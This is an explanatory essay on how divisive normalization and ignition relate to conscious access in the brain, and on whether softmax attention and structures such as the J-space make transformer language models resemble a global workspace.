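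A gain-control model fit this pattern. It divides the response to the grating by a power of the response to the mask, then adds a second term for the mask. The model explained at least 98% of the variance in the average tuning curves, although it had five free parameters for the effect of the mask.

The neurons' responses still carried a good deal of information with the mask. A simple classifier could use them to pick the correct orientation out of 12 with 82% accuracy in the more strongly suppressed monkey, compared with 90% without the mask and 8% by guessing. Reconstructing the image was much harder in that monkey, where the typical score fell from between 0.5 and 0.6 to below 0.2, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. In the other monkey, the score fell only slightly. The monkeys just had to keep their eyes still, so we don't know whether they saw the target, but people typically don't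 under these conditions.

This suggests how gain control could affect conscious access without being the same thing. Division may leave a signal in V1 too weak for later areas to use, even though it still carries information.

This suppression also doesn't seem to require consciousness. *Binocular Flash Suppression in the Primary Visual Cortex* (2014) reports that suppression had a small but reliable effect on V1 in both awake and anaesthetised macaques, and that its relative size didn't differ significantly between the two. The anaesthetised monkeys presumably weren't aware of either image, but one image still weakened the response to the other.

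### Why rivalry needs more than division

The strongest case for connecting normalization with awareness began with a 2012 experiment by Sam Ling and Randolph Blake. They measured how well people could detect a small pattern in one eye while a competing pattern in the other eye suppressed it. A large competitor had the same effect as lowering the target's contrast, which is a change in contrast gain. A small competitor reduced performance even when the target had high contrast, which is a change in response gain. The 2009 model predicts this kind of dependence on size. When people's attention was elsewhere, the small competitor's effect on response gain disappeared.

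Li, Carrasco and Heeger (2015), in *Deconstructing Interocular Suppression*, found a similar pattern in four people who judged small changes in a target's tilt. They also tested a large competitor, showing its centre to one eye and its surround, along with the target, to the other. The results fit a model in which the competitor attracts attention to its location and orientation in both eyes better than one in which attention favours one eye. In the better model, attention raises the gain for the competitor and lowers it for the target, while normalization suppresses the target further.

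These experiments explain why a suppressed image is hard to see, but not why perception alternates. If the two images are equally strong, division reduces both responses equally, so it can't make one image dominate.

A model can break it by letting the neurons' responses inhibit one another, but this inhibition can also produce rivalry where people experience none. When both eyes see the same two overlapping sets of stripes, people normally see a stable plaid. Said and Heeger (2013), in *A Model of Binocular Rivalry and Cross-orientation Suppression*, simulated a conventional rivalry model with normalization and found that the stripes of a plaid competed almost as strongly as different images in the two eyes. They added opponency neurons, which respond to differences between the eyes' inputs and so don't respond when the inputs match.

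Li, Rankin and colleagues (2017), in *Attention model of binocular rivalry*, combined these neurons with feedback from attention. For a neuron that receives input from one eye, the steady response in their model is

R = α·E / (S + Hⁿ + σⁿ)

E = ⌊Dⁿ − w_O·O⌋ · (1 + w_A·R_A)

- E is the neuron's drive after inhibition and attention have acted on it, and S is the sum of these drives across both eyes and both orientations.
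- O is the activity of the opponency neurons that favour the other eye. The brackets turn negative values into zero.
- R_A is the response of an attention neuron that prefers the same orientation.
- H is adaptation, which builds up while the neuron is active and slowly weakens it.
- α, w_O and w_A set the overall scale, the strength of inhibition and the strength of attention.

The model combines the signals from both eyes, and its attention neurons then compare the responses to the two images. If the response to one image is slightly stronger, the attention neuron for that image becomes positive and the other becomes negative. Their feedback strengthens the stronger response and weakens the other, which increases the difference. Adaptation eventually weakens the dominant response, and the other image takes over.

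When Li and colleagues switched attention off by setting w_A to zero, the responses alternated briefly and then settled at the same level. This fits EEG recordings in which the signs of rivalry largely disappeared when people attended to something else. With attention on, the outcome depended on input strength. The weakest inputs produced equal responses, fairly weak ones produced a permanent winner, stronger ones produced alternation, and the strongest produced equal responses again.

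Another experiment helps to separate the model's two sources of competition, inhibition between the eyes and attention. Experimenters swap the images between the eyes about three times a second. If the images are otherwise steady, people mostly see a rapid alternation, because one eye dominates for a while and its image keeps changing. If the images flicker quickly, people more often see one image for several seconds, even though it keeps moving from eye to eye. In the model, inhibition between the eyes has a time constant of 20 milliseconds, so it fades during the gaps in the flicker. Attention has a time constant of 150 milliseconds, so it lasts through the gaps and keeps favouring the same image. Two earlier models could reproduce only some of these results.

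The model is good evidence that normalization can take part in a competition that determines what people see, but weaker evidence about conscious access. Li and colleagues assume that the person sees the image with the stronger response, and the model has no step that broadcasts that image to memory or speech. They suggest that the attention neurons could represent visual areas beyond V1, the frontal and parietal cortex, or both, and note that researchers still disagree about whether frontal and parietal areas are directly involved in rivalry. They also warn against comparing human rivalry too closely with recordings from anaesthetised animals, because attention and inhibition may behave very differently under anaesthesia.

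The more recent *Perceptual resolution of ambiguity* (2026) still uses more than normalization to explain rivalry between colours, adding competition, attention, adaptation and recovery.

### From a graded response to ignition

Normalization can look like an all-or-none choice, but it shifts smoothly with contrast, whereas ignition is a sudden jump to activity that sustains itself. Busse, Wade and Carandini (2009) found that when two overlapping gratings had very different contrasts, the population response in V1 mostly reflected the stronger one. When the contrasts were similar, the response was closer to an average.

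Self-excitation can turn one into the other. Consider a group of neurons with the response

R = D² / (1 + D²)

This is the normalization curve for a single stimulus, with an exponent of 2 and σ = 1. Without self-excitation, the drive D is the outside input I. If the neurons also excite one another, the drive becomes D = I + 2.5R. The table shows where their activity settles if the group starts at rest and its activity moves gradually towards the value the equation gives.

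| Input I | Response without self-excitation | Response with self-excitation | Response with self-excitation after the input ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.002 | 0.003 | 0 |
| 0.10 | 0.010 | 0.028 | 0 |
| 0.11 | 0.012 | 0.825 | 0.8 |
| 0.20 | 0.038 | 0.841 | 0.8 |
| 0.50 | 0.200 | 0.879 | 0.8 |

With self-excitation, increasing the input from 0.10 to 0.11 raises the response almost thirtyfold, whereas without it the same increase barely affects the response. The activity also outlasts the input, because a response of 0.8 gives a drive of 2.5 × 0.8 = 2, and 2²/(1 + 2²) is again 0.8. With no input, any response below 0.2 dies away and any response above 0.2 settles at 0.8.

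The division is the same in both cases. It stops the response from growing without limit, but the self-excitation loop causes the jump. If the strength of self-excitation falls from 2.5 to 1, the response becomes graded again. Normalization and ignition can therefore coexist in one circuit, and we can't tell from normalization alone whether ignition will occur.

Dehaene, Claire Sergent and Changeux simulated ignition on a larger scale in 2003, using spiking neurons to model the attentional blink. Two targets could activate the lower stages of their network in parallel, but inhibited each other at the higher stages. When a target ignited the network, activity spread through the higher stages and returned along long-range connections to strengthen the response in the lower ones. A second target that arrived during this period still activated the lower stages, but often failed to ignite the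 higher ones.

The simulation predicted that people would either see the second target clearly or miss it, with few cases in between. Dehaene and his colleagues tested this by asking people to rate how visible the target was. During the blink, the ratings clustered near the two ends of the scale.

Whether the transition to conscious access is gradual or sudden may depend on the task. In 2011 Sander Nieuwenhuis and Roy de Kleijn found a gradual transition when people had to identify the target instead of detecting it, or bet on their answers instead of rating visibility. Ratings may also be a poor guide to the underlying activity, since people can sort a continuous experience into "seen" and "unseen", and an average over sudden jumps can look gradual.

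### The 2025 test of the workspace theory

Normalization's failure to produce ignition would matter less if ignition turned out not to accompany conscious access. In 2025 the Cogitate Consortium published a large test of the global neuronal workspace theory and a rival, integrated information theory, which locates consciousness mainly in the back of the cortex. Supporters of both theories had agreed on the predictions in advance.

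Researchers showed 256 participants faces, objects, letters and letter-like symbols for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds while recording their brain activity with functional magnetic resonance imaging, magnetic sensors outside the head or, in patients with epilepsy, electrodes inside the skull. Under the workspace theory, the prefrontal cortex should represent what people saw and ignite both when an image appeared and when it disappeared, since each event changes the contents of awareness.

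The results were mixed. Researchers could tell from prefrontal activity what category of image a person was seeing, but they found little sign there of some other details, such as which way a face was turned. They mostly failed to find ignition when the image disappeared. Activity in parts of the visual cortex lasted as long as the image was on the screen, but the sustained synchrony that integrated information theory predicted within the back of the cortex did not appear.

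Defenders of the workspace theory reply that the moment the image disappeared didn't matter for the task. People may have stopped thinking about the image by then, so a new ignition wasn't needed. They also argue that the recordings could have missed details carried by small, intermingled groups of prefrontal neurons. Both explanations are possible, but the first came after the result, and the theory's supporters had accepted the prediction beforehand.

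All the images were easy to see, so the experiment could not compare seen images with unseen ones. The earlier evidence for a sudden divergence between them therefore still stands, which favours the theory. The results also do not make normalization a better candidate for explaining access. Neither theory identifies consciousness with gain control, and visual activity that lasts as long as an image does would not by itself explain why the person is aware of the image.

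## Does the shared computation make transformer attention more like a global workspace?

The shared computation makes transformer attention only slightly more like a global workspace. Softmax makes a transformer's inputs compete, and a bias can change the outcome. A global workspace needs a similar competition to select what enters it. But many systems without a workspace have one too, and the features that distinguish a workspace have to come from elsewhere in the network. Recent language models do seem to have some of these features.

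An optimist can say that softmax makes inputs compete under a bias that depends on the goal, as entry to a global workspace requires. A sceptic can reply that this is only the gain control found in early vision, because rescaling signals doesn't create a bottleneck, ignition or broadcast. The likeness between softmax and normalization in the brain may also be uninformative, since so many kinds of system normalize.

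### A workspace made of attention

*On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* gives the basic argument for optimism. In this 2022 paper, Arthur Juliani and three co-authors interpret attentional control as the policy that admits only relevant information to a workspace of fixed capacity. An attention head does something similar on a small scale. Its query represents the information a position needs, and the tokens compete to supply it.

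Juliani, Kanai and Sasai (2022), in *The Perceiver Architecture is a Functional Global Workspace*, applied the idea to a variant of the transformer that squeezes very large inputs into what *Perceiver* calls "a tight latent bottleneck". At each time step, their version works as follows:

1. The workspace, a small store of fixed size, sends queries to the input modules and takes a weighted average of what they offer. This is cross-attention.
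2. The parts of the workspace attend to one another, which lets the network rework what it holds. This is self-attention.
3. The output modules send queries to the workspace and read from it.

Juliani and colleagues split an image into four quadrants and treated each as a module. In the hardest task, the network first received a symbol for "sum", "minimum" or "maximum". Plus signs then marked some of the quadrants, and finally a digit appeared in each quadrant. The network had to apply the operation to the digits in the marked quadrants, so it had to use its memory of the earlier cues to select the digits.

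They compared the full design with versions that lacked cross-attention, self-attention or both. The table shows the proportion of correct answers.

| Version | Name the digit, new location | Name the digit, with distractor | Recall the digit from two steps back, with distractor | Cued calculation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full Perceiver | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.56 |
| No self-attention | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.32 | 0.56 |
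| No cross-attention | 0.08 | 0.83 | 0.32 | 0.02 |
| Neither | 0.06 | 0.75 | 0.51 | 0.03 |

Cross-attention clearly helped when the digit moved to a quadrant where it had never appeared in training. The versions without it read the quadrants in a fixed order, so what they had learned about one quadrant didn't carry over to another. The other results are less clear. When the simplest task included a distractor, the full Perceiver did no better than the version with neither kind of attention. Juliani and colleagues write that only the full version beat chance on the cued calculation, but in their table the version without self-attention has the same score.

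The experiment included no version with attention but without softmax, so it can't show that softmax's competition made the Perceiver like a global workspace. The Perceiver also has a shared central store, which ordinary transformers lack. *A Neuro-mimetic Realization of the Common Model of Cognition via Hebbian Learning* (2023) points out that the Perceiver combines this store with attention and input and output modules.

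### Is it only gain control?

The sceptic is right that the softmax formula contains no bottleneck, ignition or broadcast. But calling softmax early gain control is misleading in two ways.

Reynolds and Heeger write that normalization appears to operate at multiple, perhaps all, stages of the visual system. They propose that attention acts at each stage and that its effects accumulate from one to the next. Finding normalization in a system therefore doesn't tell us whether the system belongs early or late in processing.

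Softmax also controls gain poorly. Because it has no σ, a head passes on a full-sized average however weak its inputs are. RMSNorm does more to keep activity in range. Softmax attention instead determines where a position gets its content. A cone cell that adapts to the background light still responds to its own small patch of the image, whereas an attention head can bring in information from thousands of words earlier.

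However, a system can move information around without having a workspace. In *A Case for AI Consciousness* (2024), the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini distinguish a shared workspace from a pairwise architecture, in which modules communicate directly. Self-attention is pairwise. If 100 positions can all attend to one another, each head makes 10,000 comparisons between queries and keys. If they shared a workspace with four slots instead, they would need 400 comparisons to write to it and 400 to read from it, and everything they exchanged would have to fit into those slots.

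### How much can normalization tell us?

Suppose we don't know whether a system has a workspace, and then learn that it normalizes. Bayes' rule gives the new odds:

odds after = odds before × P(evidence | workspace) / P(evidence | no workspace)

The fraction is the likelihood ratio. The table starts from a 10% chance that the system has a workspace, or odds of 1 to 9. All the probabilities are invented.

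| Evidence | Probability with a workspace | Probability without one | Likelihood ratio | New chance of a workspace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It normalizes | 0.99 | 0.95 | 1.04 | 10.4% |
| It normalizes, if this is rarer without a workspace | 0.99 | 0.50 | 1.98 | 18.0% |
| It doesn't normalize | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 2.2% |
| It passes a good test for ignition | 0.80 | 0.10 | 8.00 | 47.1% |

If nearly everything normalizes, finding normalization in a system barely changes the odds that it is a global workspace. Even if every workspace had to normalize, the ratio in the first row could rise only to 1/0.95, or about 1.05. Not finding normalization would be more informative, because workspaces usually have it.

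The argument depends on how common normalization is in systems without a workspace. The fly antennal lobe, single cone cells and anaesthetised visual cortex suggest that it is very common, but they are not a random sample. For the question of which transformers have a workspace, the ratio is very close to 1, because nearly all transformers use softmax attention. According to *small models have a global workspace*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, some small language models have workspace-like structure and others don't. Softmax can't explain this difference, because all of these models use it. The post links the difference to modern pretraining, and not to size or instruction tuning.

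*Does the Workspace Do the Work?* (He and Wu, 2026) provides more direct evidence from small networks with built-in workspaces. In one design, four modules competed to put messages into a broadcast that all of them received. The two trained networks answered every test question correctly, but 2,017 of 2,048 answers stayed correct when He and Wu set everything the modules received from the broadcast to zero. One module could read all the records, so it had learned to work alone. In another design, He and Wu gave all the messages equal weight instead of weighting them with softmax, and the modules still used the broadcast.

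In these networks, competition for entry was neither necessary nor sufficient to make a broadcast useful. But a theorist who thinks a workspace must select its contents wouldn't count the equal-weight design as a complete workspace.

However, *The Ignition Index* found that information about a sentence becomes readable more abruptly from one layer to the next in ordinary transformers than in two Mamba models, which process text with a recurrent state instead of attention. The average steepness was 130.0 in the transformers and 68.7 in the Mamba models. If this steepness measured ignition, softmax attention would be real evidence for a workspace.

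There are several reasons for doubt. The gap is about half a standard deviation, so if the scores are roughly normally distributed, a transformer score would be higher than a Mamba score only about 64% of the time. The paper's formula gives the width of a transition as 4.39 divided by its steepness, so both averages correspond to transitions less than a tenth of a layer wide, too narrow to tell apart with one measurement per layer. The steepness also didn't rise with input strength as predicted, although ignition in the brain is a threshold in input strength.

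*Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026) extends the workspace analysis to Mamba, which has no softmax attention. If Mamba can have a workspace, then a workspace does not require softmax attention.

### Looking for the parts of a workspace

A more useful approach is to check for the parts of a workspace one at a time. In 2023 Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues derived four conditions from the theory:

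- The system has specialised modules that work in parallel.
- A workspace of limited capacity creates a bottleneck, with a mechanism that selects what enters.
- The workspace broadcasts its contents to all the modules.
- What enters next depends on what the workspace already contains.

*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes a set of proposed indicators of consciousness that cover global workspace theory and other theories. It reports that the researchers who proposed them think engineers could probably use existing methods to build systems with most of the indicators. Those researchers found no existing system that was a strong candidate for consciousness.

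In 2026, researchers at Anthropic led by Wes Gurnee reported that the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 contains a workspace-like structure that nobody had designed. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) contains three separate assessments of the finding.

Gurnee's team looked for content that the model was ready to put into words. For each word or word piece in the vocabulary, they found the direction in a layer's activity that, averaged over many contexts, most increased the chance of the model producing that word or piece later. They call this set of directions the J-space, and it accounts for less than 10% of the variance in any layer's activity.

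In one experiment, the model read a passage in Spanish and the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. When asked what language the passage was in, the model answered "French", and when asked for the word for "hello" in that language, it answered "Bonjour". But when it continued the passage, it kept writing in Spanish. The J-space seems to matter much more for flexible reasoning than for routine prediction.

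Neel Nanda, who leads work on the inner mechanisms of language models at Google DeepMind, reproduced the core results in another model, Qwen 3.6 27B. Nanda is convinced that models have a kind of working memory for intermediate steps, but takes no position on whether it is a global workspace.

### Limited capacity

In each head, the softmax weights for a given position sum to one. This limits each token's share of that position's attention, but not how many tokens can contribute. Because every position has its own set of weights, the total attention in a head grows with the length of the text.

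The residual stream is a better candidate for a global workspace. At each position, everything that one layer passes to the next has to fit into one vector, which Nanda describes as a bottleneck between layers. But each position has its own vector, and in current models these vectors have thousands of entries.

The J-space looks more restricted. It holds about 25 active concepts at a time, many of which overlap. Later analyses grouped them into one or two coherent ideas per layer and about six in total, compared with the three or four items people can hold in working memory. When the model had to keep a concept in mind while doing arithmetic, its performance fell moderately, as one would expect if the tasks shared a limited resource. However, Butlin and his co-authors warn that the method may underestimate the true capacity because it can miss concepts that have no single entry in the model's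 vocabulary.

Researchers disagree about whether a workspace needs limited capacity. In *Could a Large Language Model be Conscious?* (2023), the philosopher David Chalmers says this requirement isn't obvious. He suggests that a powerful AI system might make large amounts of information available to many subsystems without any special workspace.

In *Coordination Among Neural Modules Through a Shared Global Workspace*, Goyal et al. (2022) made specialist modules compete for a narrow shared channel. They argue that this limit encourages the modules to specialise and helps coordinate them.

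If Chalmers is right, the missing bottleneck counts less against transformers. But the optimist's argument from softmax also weakens, because a system with room for all its inputs has less need to make them compete.

### A single shared competition

Softmax runs a separate competition for every position and head, and none of them has access to the weights in the others. The residual stream can connect them over several layers, since what one layer selects affects the queries of the next.

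Some findings suggest that this produces a shared outcome. When Claude received ambiguous evidence, its early layers represented the ambiguity, while the J-space in later layers quickly settled on one interpretation. When the model was asked to calculate (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, 21, then 42, then 49 appeared in the J-space before it answered. When it was asked how many legs an animal has, replacing "ant" with "spider" in the J-space changed its answer from 6 to 8. The contents of the J-space therefore affect what comes next, as the fourth condition requires.

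*Probing the "Conscious" Mind* found something similar in models that answer questions about images. Just before the model answered, a question about colour made colour easier to read from its internal state, and a question about identity did the same for the object's name. Concepts became readable early in training, but this selection became reliable only later. The attention formula stayed the same throughout, so the improvement must have come from what the network learned.

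It's still unclear how content gets into the J-space, and therefore whether softmax acts as its gate. Butlin and his co-authors accept that language models contain a privileged set of representations, but are less sure that these form a unified stream, in which all the contents share mechanisms and influence one another. One mechanism might make a number available for arithmetic while an unrelated one makes a rhyme available for poetry. In that case, there would be no shared competition for softmax to implement.

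### Keeping the winner active

Softmax has no memory, so each layer computes its attention weights from scratch. The residual stream keeps what an attention layer adds until a later layer cancels it, but no loop strengthens that content, and the stream ends at the last layer. *From cacophony to hierarchy* notes that the J-space findings concern a single pass and don't establish the recurrence that several theories of consciousness require.

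Dehaene and Naccache suggest that depth might partly substitute for time, because successive layers can carry out successive steps. At their suggestion, Anthropic tested whether the J-space helps the model bridge a delay. The model saw sequences in which the first word determined the last, so a sequence that began with "violin" always ended with "river". Preliminary results suggest that removing the J-space impaired the model's predictions when many words separated the pair, but not when they were adjacent. This resembles a test in which people seem to need awareness to link two events separated by a gap. But the model could also attend directly to "violin" at any time, so it didn't have to keep the word active.

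Generated text is a more promising way to keep content available. At the end of each pass, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, applies softmax and picks one token. Bridle coined the term softmax for this use. It comes closer to workspace entry than the softmax inside an attention head does, because the whole model has one competition with one winner, and the winner stays in the text, where every later position can attend to it. It's also a severe bottleneck, since each choice from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens conveys fewer than 17 bits.

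Some information can bypass this bottleneck, because later positions can also attend to the internal vectors of earlier ones. But attention carries information only from lower layers to higher ones, so a result that first appears in the last layer can get back to the first layer only through the chosen token.

The loop still lacks important features of ignition. Ignition in the brain amplifies the original sensory signals, but choosing a token doesn't strengthen the activity that produced it. New tokens also don't displace old ones until the text reaches the model's maximum length. Dehaene and Naccache point out that a model's sense of time is probably very unlike ours, because its whole past is available at once.

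### Broadcast

*"Theater of Mind" for LLMs* (2026) contrasts two ways of connecting AI agents: a shared "blackboard", which each agent has to check for new information, and a global workspace, which sends it to all of them. Self-attention is closer to the blackboard. A position gets a token's content only if its query matches the token's key, so useful information can go unread.

The residual stream is more like a broadcast, because every later layer at the same position receives whatever a head writes to it. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* calls this information globally available, but only within a single pass. Attention is still needed to move it to other positions. Gurnee's team found that some heads copy J-space content more strongly and faithfully than other content, and called them broadcast heads. Butlin and his co-authors consider this evidence inconclusive because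 it relies on averages, and individual heads might carry only part of the J-space. There is also little evidence that language models contain distinct modules to receive a broadcast.

Receiving information isn't the same as using it, and He and Wu designed a test to tell the difference. In their main network, one module knows who holds each object and another knows where each person is. Asked "Where is the football?", the network needs both. Suppose Jeff has the football and is in the room, while Bill is in the hospital. He and Wu replace the first module's message with one taken from a different story, in which Bill has the football and is in the kitchen. There are then three possible answers:

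- "Room" means that the second module ignored the message.
- "Kitchen" means that the message already contained the answer and the module just passed it on.
- "Hospital" means that the module took Bill's name from the message and looked up his location in its own memory.

Workspace theory predicts the last of these, because a broadcast is supposed to let other processes combine it with their own information. In the four main networks, 97.2% of the answers were of this kind, compared with 0.4% without the replacement. The message worked by changing the second module's query. When He and Wu restored the original query but left the new message in place, the original answer returned in 2,047 of 2,048 cases. In these networks the broadcast acts much like an attentional template, since it determines what information a module selects next.

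The same test worked on an ordinary transformer, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. The model generated a name and later had to look it up in a table of codes. Replacing the internal representation of the name raised the number of answers that combined the new name with the original table from 12 to 71 out of 128. For nearly all the answers that changed, He and Wu could undo or reproduce the effect by altering only the attention weights at the answer's position, in the layers that read the table. This is good evidence that softmax attention can serve part of a workspace's function by letting one process use another's result. However, the test involved only one sender and one reader, and the effect was far from complete.

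### Could a workspace be built from softmax?

Reynolds and Heeger suggest that evolution may have co-opted older normalization circuits for attention. Their model makes this plausible because it only adds a gain that favours some inputs to the existing division. But they offer the idea as speculation and don't compare species or trace how the circuits evolved.

To become a global workspace, a network with softmax attention would also need a small shared store, a way to leave the store empty when nothing should enter, a connection from the store to every module, and a loop to keep the winning content active. He and Wu's main network has most of these. In each of four rounds, a softmax weighs the modules' messages against an empty option, and every module receives the resulting mixture before it next reads its own memory. But the network resets after every token it produces, and He and Wu didn't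 test it for ignition.

A simple loop could add ignition. Let one content compete with an empty option whose score is fixed at 4. The content's score is its input I plus 8 times its own current weight p:

p = exp(I + 8p) / (exp(I + 8p) + exp(4))

If p starts at zero and the network applies this rule repeatedly, an input of 1.0 leads to a weight of only 0.10, while an input of 1.1 leads to 0.99. The higher weight also persists, settling at 0.98 after I returns to zero. Without the feedback term 8p, the weights would be 0.047 and 0.052, and both would fall once the input ended. As with normalization, the feedback loop produces the threshold and the memory, while softmax only makes the content and the empty option compete.

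Training may already have co-opted transformer attention in a similar way. Dehaene and Naccache stress that Claude's designers never separated modules from a workspace, and that something like this separation emerged because it was useful for flexible planning. If so, the J-space uses attention for a purpose the mechanism's inventors didn't intend, much as visual attention may use circuits that first served gain control.

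Researchers could test what softmax contributes by training matched models with softmax and with another rule for weighting inputs, then looking for a J-space in each. They could also show a model images at gradually increasing contrast, as Dehaene and Naccache propose. If the model has ignition, the J-space should switch on suddenly at some contrast, while activity in earlier layers rises smoothly.
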